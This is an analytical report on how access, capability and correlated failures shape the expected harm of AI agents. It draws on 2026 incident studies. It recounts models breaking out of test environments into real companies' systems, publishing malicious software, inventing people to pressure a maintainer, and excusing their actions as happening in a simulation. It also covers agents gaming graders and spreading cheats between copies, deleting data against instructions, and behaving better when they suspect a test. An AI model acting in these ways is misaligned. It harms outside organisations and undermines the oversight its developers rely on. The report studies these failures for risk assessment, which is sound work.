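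IMDA's list of what affects the impact of a failure covers factors outside the model: the use case, access to sensitive data and external systems, and the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions. It omits the model's capability. The omission is reasonable in a guide for companies that mostly buy their models from someone else, and IMDA says the list is not exhaustive. But a company that followed the list literally might replace its model with a much more capable one and leave its estimate of impact unchanged.

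### The case for starting with the surroundings

Stix and colleagues write about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. They call capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors, and deployment context, affordances and permissions "extrinsic" ones. They argue that policymakers should act on the extrinsic factors now. Most of their argument also applies to smaller failures.

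They would prefer a framework based on capabilities and propensities, but they think none is ready because researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities a model would need to cause a loss of control. Researchers also disagree about what those capabilities consist of. For example, some think a model would have to be able to copy itself to other machines to survive and spread on its own, and others do not.

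There is also no agreement on how much of a capability is dangerous. Stix and colleagues compare the thresholds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had set for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's depended on whether AI development had sped up substantially. These measure different things, and neither refers directly to loss of control. Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous in combination, and there is no accepted method for adding them up.

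A manager can decide whether an agent may delete records without settling any of these disputes. Stix and colleagues recommend that an organisation first decide whether the context is high-stakes and look for ways a failure could spread to connected systems. It should then ask whether the task needs each affordance and what harm that affordance would make possible. Finally, it should cut permissions to the minimum the task requires, which computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

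They also separate the severity of a disaster from its cause. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that the model pursues something its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, malfunctions might still happen occasionally, and the same access would make them just as dangerous.

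Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has drawbacks. An agent without access to the billing system can't fix it, and companies and governments will have growing reasons to grant more access as agents improve. Stix and colleagues also expect that much more advanced systems might persuade people to give them more permissions, or find ways around the restrictions.

Under the framework, organisations should consider every action an affordance could enable, but those actions depend on who or what is using it, a difficulty the framework covers only briefly. A command line lets a weak model run a few simple programs, but it may give a strong one a way into the rest of the network. So an organisation can avoid asking exactly which capabilities lead to catastrophe, but it still needs a decent estimate of what its model can do. The framework also relies on scenarios and established security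 practice, and includes no trial of how much harm it prevents.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models makes them consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its setting allows it to do) as well as its capabilities. The code counts the degree of human oversight as an affordance. A developer is better placed to assess all of this than a dental practice, which can study its own database settings but can do little to study the model.

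### How the factors affect one another

Changing one factor often changes another. For example, IMDA's guide lists access to external systems as a factor affecting both impact and likelihood. An agent with web access can leak data or disrupt other people's systems, which raises h. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page, which raises p. If connecting the agent doubled both, expected harm would quadruple.

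A capable model may find ways to get access that nobody meant to give it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into an internal software system during a cybersecurity evaluation and used its file names as a hidden message board. Formal permissions don't limit harm if the model can get past them, so a safety officer has to ask what access the agent could obtain as well as what access it has.

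People can widen access too. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the framework, describes how developers and customers might deliberately give capable systems broad access to important work because they underestimate the risk or want quick gains. It also describes how a system might exploit weaknesses to expand its own access, and notes that both could happen together. People naturally give bigger jobs to a model that handles small ones well, so capability can lead to broader permissions even when the model never breaks a rule.

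A model that has such an opportunity may not use it. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, studied agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. An agent that lacked either the ability or the motive would pose much less risk of this kind.

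Capability can also reduce harm. Many accidents with agents are blunders, and a more competent agent should make fewer of them. It might, for example, realise that a command was about to delete live records, and stop. It would also conceal fewer failures if it hid the same share of them. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks and hides one failure in ten conceals a failure once in 1,000 tasks, while one that fails once in 500 tasks does so once in 5,000.

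This gain could easily be lost if the better agent also wrote more convincing reports, because its concealed failures might then go unnoticed for longer. In the billing example, a delay of 100 days instead of 20 would cancel the fivefold improvement. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the formula's result, since it tends to make accidental failures less likely but also to increase the harm that a failure or a deliberate misuse of access could do.

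Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula, because different kinds of harm depend on them in different ways. A person with bad intentions can do severe damage with a system that has very little autonomy, so a low autonomy score would make the estimate too low. The same objection would apply here if h were a product of scores for capability, permissions and context. Estimating h separately for each deployment, by working through what the agent could do there and who would be affected, is safer. The formula then multiplies only a number of tasks, a probability and an amount of harm, each of which has a plain meaning.

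### Harm that others pass on

Even a careful estimate of what a model can do may be too low, because other systems and people act on its output. IMDA's guide describes an agent in a supply chain that invents an inventory figure, which may lead later steps to order far too much or far too little stock. The agent may have had no permission to spend anything, but the ordering system did, and it used the figure as if it were correct.

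An agent with read-only access can therefore still cause harm through the people who rely on its output. IMDA is right that an agent that can only read a database cannot change it. But if the agent leaves a penicillin allergy out of its summary of a patient's record, a dentist in a hurry, who has much wider permissions than the agent, may prescribe penicillin. Finding the worst credible outcome requires following the output to whoever uses it, and then to whoever relies on them. Stix and colleagues recommend looking for such chains in ordinary deployments as well as high-stakes ones, and expect the worst chains where systems are complex and people have little time to respond.

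People can also combine the work of several agents into something that none of them would have done alone. Anderson describes a hacking group that used one set of Claude agents to break an espionage campaign into tasks that each looked harmless, and another set to carry them out.

Agents may extend one another's abilities in the same way. On the hidden message board, OpenAI's agents used attack methods that other agents had posted, and Anderson thinks this may have let them succeed where they would otherwise have failed. But he also reports an Anthropic test in which coordinated agents found about as many security flaws as agents working separately with the same amount of computation. He suspects that coordination helps more in real attacks, because defenders have less time to respond when many things happen at once.

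### Why copies can fail together

Multiplying by the number of tasks gives the right average, but it leaves out whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. That difference matters in a third invented example, where a company runs 100 copies of an agent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting its batch of records on a given day. Staff can repair up to ten batches a day at $100 each. If more than ten are corrupted, the company has to close for the day, which costs it $1 million.

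If the copies fail independently, about one batch fails every ten days. The expected cost is $10 a day, and the chance of a closure is practically zero. But if the copies fail only because of a shared fault, which makes all 100 fail on the same day once in 1,000 days, the expected cost is $1,000 a day, even though the average number of failures is the same. The company might also run the agents for two years without seeing a failure and conclude that they were unusually reliable.

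Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so an unusual input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Human clerks also make some mistakes together, for example when their manual is wrong, but they differ in training, mood and habits. Anderson describes two other ways copies can go wrong together. Bad behaviour can spread between agents through messages and shared work, and many agents can meet the same problem in a shared environment, such as a company's central code store or a popular website. In that case, one event can do far more damage than anyone who studied a single agent would expect.

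In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how cheating spreads between them. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was wrong. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that used a trick to pass the test.

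When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout, and every agent had instructions not to cheat.

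So p can depend heavily on the model's surroundings, even though it seemed to depend mainly on the model. When Vaid added one sentence telling single agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company that tested one copy and found it honest would have badly underestimated how many of the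 256 would cheat.

The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. The results show that copies can fail together, but give only a rough idea of how often they do in ordinary work.

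Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents raised the alarm, so copies of one model do not always behave alike.

A cheat that has been caught can still lead other agents to cheat if they can see it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the submitted code and rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it there still cheated. A reviewer that is another copy of the same model can also share the fault it is looking for. Anderson recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever misled the agents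 is less likely to mislead the monitor.

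## What has the same kind of AI misbehaviour done in different settings?

AI agents sometimes overstep a limit to finish a task. In 2026 this led to a false tip that got no further than a police website's spam records, and to break-ins at several real companies. The damage depended heavily on what the agents could reach and whom they were dealing with. But the cases usually differed in model and task as well as access, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in damage comes from access alone.

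### Four tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. The exercises measure what a model could do for a hacker, so Anthropic ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products.

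Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but there was a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The four incidents comprised seven runs, and in each run a single copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

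| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered one security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took user data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; in one run, also deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
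| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's details | The model used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic says that in the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. The models had enough skill to do this kind of damage in any exercise with an open connection. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been sealed off as planned.

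That is plausible for these models, because they got out through an open path, but it would be less safe to assume it of every model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic also checked its recent internal tests and reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that models had exploited various mistakes in how staff set up the test environments, but had not compromised any system outside them. The models were apparently just as ready to exploit a mistake when it gave them access to nothing important. Anthropic gives no details of these cases, so it is hard to say how similar the behaviour was.

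### A known failure with worse results

Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much.

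The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79 per cent to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. At one point the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

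Anthropic had seen both failures before in milder forms. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials. Anthropic considers the incidents more severe instances of these failures, and writes that the incidents changed its view of "how severe the consequences of these known alignment failure modes can be".

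This fits the idea that a familiar cause can have new consequences in a different setting. But Anthropic also thinks the behaviour was worse than anything it had previously reported. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish its software, and even looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. Some of the extra harm may therefore have come from a stronger tendency to misbehave rather than from the new setting.

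Mythos 5's training is a closer comparison because it involves one model in two settings. Developers train models partly on practice tasks that use mock websites. In about 1 in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that its surroundings were simulated. It guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other people's accounts. In one task, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

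The website was fake, so nobody lost money. Mythos 5 used the same justification during the incident, when that justification was wrong, and outsiders had to deal with the results. The disposition may not have been quite the same in both cases, because a correct belief that a website is fake is a fairly good reason to expect no harm. Anthropic still worries about the inference from "this is simulated" to "aggressive actions are fine", since a model may be unable to tell whether a situation is simulated.

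### The worst conduct and the worst impact

When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it judged that the most serious impact came from Opus 4.7, which got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. But it was most concerned by the conduct of Mythos 5. This suggests that the cause of an incident doesn't determine its severity, since otherwise we would expect the most misaligned model to have done the most damage.

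Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. This was careless, though less alarming than Mythos 5's long effort to explain away the evidence. The difference in impact came largely from which systems each model reached. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The repository's security systems removed the software within an hour. A hospital or bank that installed it in that hour would probably have suffered more harm.

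The internal research model, the newest of the three models in the first report, stopped without any outside intervention. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Later experiments suggested that it was lucky the model stopped. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, letting it take up to ten more actions, and it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the re-runs. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. Evidence that the target was real therefore did make the model back off, but only occasionally.

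A small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100. But if a model that carried on once would nearly always carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

The early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit. The quit command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to finish and broke into an outside system. It was still reckless, but a working quit command would probably have ended the run before it affected anyone.

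### The same model in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, also during a cybersecurity challenge without the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in this case AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so that agents could download tools.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these came from 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

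All seven models had the same open connection, so these figures mostly reflect differences between models. They are good evidence that some models overstep limits more often than others, but weak evidence about the effect of access, because AISI did not run the exercise with the connection closed. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, which may have raised the figures.

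A comparison with Anthropic's incident is more useful for judging severity. In AISI's most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though a few of the 19 actions had limited effects.

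The same model tried to spread malicious software in both tests, with an open connection and without filters. In Anthropic's test, it published to a repository that didn't require human review, and 15 systems installed the software. In AISI's test, it needed a maintainer's approval and did not get it. The tasks and instructions also differed, so the whole difference can't be attributed to human review, but AISI's result could easily have been different with a less careful maintainer. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

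AISI also noticed much sooner than Anthropic. Its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic reached two of the first three affected organisations before its July report, and neither had noticed anything. The runs had ended long before Anthropic's review, so an earlier review would mainly have helped the victims repair the damage.

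Both organisations responded by restricting access. AISI now requires its staff to justify an internet connection for each evaluation. In a later account of the incident, AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Seven runs are too few to measure how often a model behaves like this, so Anthropic built a simulated version. An AI auditor stood in for the internet and gave each model a task it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

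Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of 150 runs. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figures were 31 and 33 per cent. Opus 4.7, the model with the most serious real impact, did so in only 22 per cent, so ranking the models by this test would have put it near the bottom. The scenario drew on several incidents, though, and may not have suited the kind of mistake that Opus 4.7 made.

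If all 150 simulated runs used Mythos 5, it took severe actions in about 123 of them, none of which harmed anyone because the simulation had no outsiders in it. One run with a real connection affected 15 systems. The rate of misbehaviour therefore doesn't determine how much harm results.

Anthropic advises caution about the rates, which are probably higher than a fixed environment would give because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. The situations were also simulated, so any model that thought so was right. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. In about a quarter of these runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

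Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the AISI exercise and found reason to doubt that excuse. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

The rates also vary with the type of task. In a second set of simulations, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a closed environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried in 70 per cent. Mythos 5.1 never tried, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking exercises, so neither rate is a general measure of its disposition.

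### Changing what the model knows

Researchers can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting by comparing cases that involve different models. Anthropic's re-runs come closer to doing so because they keep the model and most of its history the same. Researchers take the record of an incident, edit it at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. They mainly changed the information given to the model.

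Stronger evidence that the target was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. Just before it committed to its plan, the evidence raised the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of re-runs with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of those re-runs.

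Reminding the model which systems were in scope worked well at first, but the effect wore off. The model stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent when it had read the reminder three turns earlier. A single reminder at the start might not work for long in an agent that takes nearly 2,000 actions in a run, as this one did.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of information. Anthropic re-ran it from when it was dealing with the real company and compared the effects of three additions.

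| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| A record showing a real, long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

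The model already believed the company was real, so further proof changed little. Once it read that it was not authorised, it acted against the company about a third as often, and the share of those actions that were more harmful fell from 30 per cent to 9 per cent. Telling the model it lacked permission therefore seems to have made it misbehave less often and made a typical case less severe.

The second effect is uncertain because the percentages look like fractions of 48 re-runs, which would make 2.1 per cent a single re-run. The notice was also only text, and the connection stayed open, so a model could have ignored the notice.

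The original prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and did not specify which systems the models were allowed to touch. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

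In one experiment, Anthropic did change what a model could do. It edited the internal research model's instructions to include a command for ending the task, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. In re-runs that started when its target disappeared, the model used the command every time within four turns. In re-runs that started later, after the model had debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. The extra option made harmful behaviour rarer, but it is unknown whether it also made the remaining cases less harmful. The promise of no penalty may have contributed as much as the command did.

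### Smaller cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that came to light in October: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round a token or fee requirement for access to data, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

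The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than Mythos 5. On 18 July, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

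Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. If the website had passed it on, a detective might have wasted hours or questioned somebody who happened to fit a description, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same.

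Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That is close to the recklessness in the break-ins. The false tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model had no obvious restriction to work around and may have done what the exercise suggested. That model was also less capable than Mythos 5 and had a much less dangerous opportunity, so we can't tell from the mild outcome whether capability or opportunity mattered more.

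Anthropic addressed both the cause and the access. It is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Meanwhile, it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

In two cases from 2025, ordinary products overstepped their instructions. Stix and colleagues describe how an AI system from Replit, which makes programming software, deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before any irreversible action, including a purchase.

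Both systems did something their users had not authorised, and the potential loss depended on what they were connected to. The Operator user stood to lose roughly the price of the purchase, while the Replit user could have lost the value of the database. A payment limit or a database login without permission to delete data would have reduced the loss even if the agents had behaved the same way. But the products had different developers, models and tasks, and two anecdotes can't show that the incidents had a common cause beyond both agents ignoring an instruction.

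Stix and colleagues place both cases in their mildest category, "deviation", for events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. Because the label describes how an event turned out rather than why it happened, an agent that deleted a hospital's only copy of its records for the same reason could belong in a worse category.

### How close the experiments come

None of the experiments by Anthropic or AISI isolates the effect of access on harm. To do that, researchers would have to give one model the same task many times and randomly vary only its tools or permissions, such as whether it can delete records or reach the internet. They would then record how often it overstepped its limits and how much harm each case could do.

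Part of the result would be true by definition, because an agent that cannot delete records will not delete any. But researchers can't work out in advance what the agent will do instead. It might give up, or it might find another route that does just as much damage.

Anthropic's tests of auto mode provide a little evidence about this. Auto mode is a safeguard in its programming product Claude Code that checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic applied it to the records of the first three incidents and found that it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's during the attack on the real company, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's, perhaps because those looked like a normal exercise. For at least two of the models, many more of the same actions would therefore have been blocked if a customer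 had been using auto mode than were blocked in the test.

Anthropic then re-ran the models from the points where auto mode had blocked them. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, and auto mode blocked it again. The same restriction may therefore reduce harm more for one model than another. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests and does not know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got past auto mode.

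We can't get a general figure from the incidents either, partly because nobody knows how many similar runs ended harmlessly. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got internet access, and found six that led to break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. In August it found a seventh among records that this search had missed. It then searched some 481 million records, which included many other kinds of work, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. If few of the 141,006 runs actually had internet access, the rate among those that did would be much higher. At AISI, where every run had internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs.

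Severity is even harder to average. Nine runs of Mythos 5 at AISI caused no harm that investigators have found, while one run at Anthropic put malicious software on 15 outside systems. The model had internet access in both tests, so an average figure for the harm would predict neither result well.

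## Can AI risk rise while misbehaviour becomes rarer?

AI risk can rise while misbehaviour becomes rarer if the harm per incident grows faster than the number of incidents falls. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. In the same passage, it says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released, meaning the risk that the model acts in ways its developers did not intend.

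Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. The rating covers only the risk that a model inside a powerful organisation uses its access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does. The seasoned guide is more careful, but people hire him for harder climbs and he can take them to more remote places, which can add more danger than his care removes.

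Anthropic gives three reasons why the risk from Mythos Preview can rise even if misbehaviour becomes rarer. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request, especially if it is very good at hacking. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, which makes casual oversight more difficult. And because it usually works well on its own, people have an incentive to give it more powerful tools and watch it less closely. In the formula for expected harm, all three mainly raise h, the mean harm per failure.

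Someone who has already chosen a route should still hire a seasoned guide, because the extra danger associated with such guides comes mostly from the harder climbs they lead. The same advice is less certain for AI. A firm that switched to Mythos Preview and kept the same tasks and permissions would probably have fewer incidents, but a more capable model could do more damage with the same access.

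The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* criticises the climbing comparison because climbers can decide to stay at home, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane. This objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it matters for deciding who should have a say in how much access a model gets.

### Fewer incidents, worse results

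Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents when its own staff used Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. If it had been able to stop only that researcher's jobs, the same carelessness would have affected nobody else.

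Another incident depended more on capability. In a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. A weaker model with the same tendency to overdo things would have failed to break out, so it would have had no successful method to post.

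These earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the model before them. Every assessment that isolated the model's propensities suggested less risk. Anthropic's automated audits did not reveal how severe the incidents could be, because long sessions on networked computers are hard to simulate. The company had also introduced a 24-hour check before staff could use the model as an agent. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the team recommended going ahead. Anthropic later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally.

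The evidence is weaker for the version that Anthropic released. The company changed the training several times in response to the incidents and saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final model, though the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The claim that the released model carried the greatest risk is therefore based on a judgement about the damage a rare failure could do, rather than on damage already observed.

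### The break-even

If a model misbehaves less often, risk still rises when the harm per event grows by a larger factor than the frequency falls. In terms of tasks (N), chance per task (p) and mean harm (h), the new total is higher than the old one when:

h(new) ÷ h(old) > [N(old) × p(old)] ÷ [N(new) × p(new)]

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of the system card, gives results for a test of destructive actions in production systems, meaning systems in live use. The failure rate was 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for the final version of Mythos Preview. If those rates applied to real work, harm per event would have to grow by these factors to cancel the improvement:

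| Mythos Preview compared with | Same number of tasks | 3 times as many | 10 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 31 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.03 |

The often quoted fall from 25 to 0.8 per cent leaves out the model in between. Mythos Preview improved about tenfold on its immediate predecessor. If customers also gave it ten times as much work, a rise of about 3 per cent in harm per event would cancel the gain. A firm might prefer to compare the risk per task, because more work also brings more benefits, but people outside the firm bear the total risk.

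A change in the mix of work could produce a 31-fold rise in harm. Suppose a destructive action costs $100 in a practice database and $100,000 in a live one, and 1 per cent of the old model's work involved live databases. The mean harm per destructive action is then about $1,100. It would grow 31-fold if the share of live work rose to 34 per cent, and tenfold if the share rose to 11 per cent. A company could plausibly raise the share to 11 per cent within months of deciding that it trusted a model.

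The break-even is also less precise than it looks, because a low failure rate may be based on very few failures. In a test of 250 runs, for example, a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean two failures. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 0.1 to 2.9 per cent, so the break-even against Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from about 9 to 260.

### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

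Developers often include situations with an available destructive shortcut when they test models for destructive actions. Most ordinary tasks offer no such shortcut, so any model's failure rate should usually be much lower in everyday use. That alone would not change the break-even, which depends on the ratio between the two models' failure rates. If both failed a hundred times less often in real work, the ratio would still be 31. But there are several reasons to expect the ratio to change too.

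One problem is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that it privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. If the same share applied to the test of destructive actions, and the model never failed when it was suspicious, its failure rate in the remaining runs would be about 1.1 per cent and the break-even would drop from 31 to 22. If the 29 per cent is about right, this problem could therefore explain some of the improvement but nowhere near all of it.

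The improvement also varied with the situation. In external evaluations, testers gave Mythos Preview a made-up record in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards. It was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. A model can therefore misbehave less on average but more in a particular setting, and customers may encounter that setting more or less often than testers do.

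The risk per task also rises with the length of the task. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something destructive in each ten minutes of work. Over an eight-hour task, that chance grows to 4.7 per cent. A newer model could be several times safer per minute and still do something destructive in a larger share of its tasks, because people give it much longer ones. A test that used only short tasks would show the improvement per minute but not the higher risk per task.

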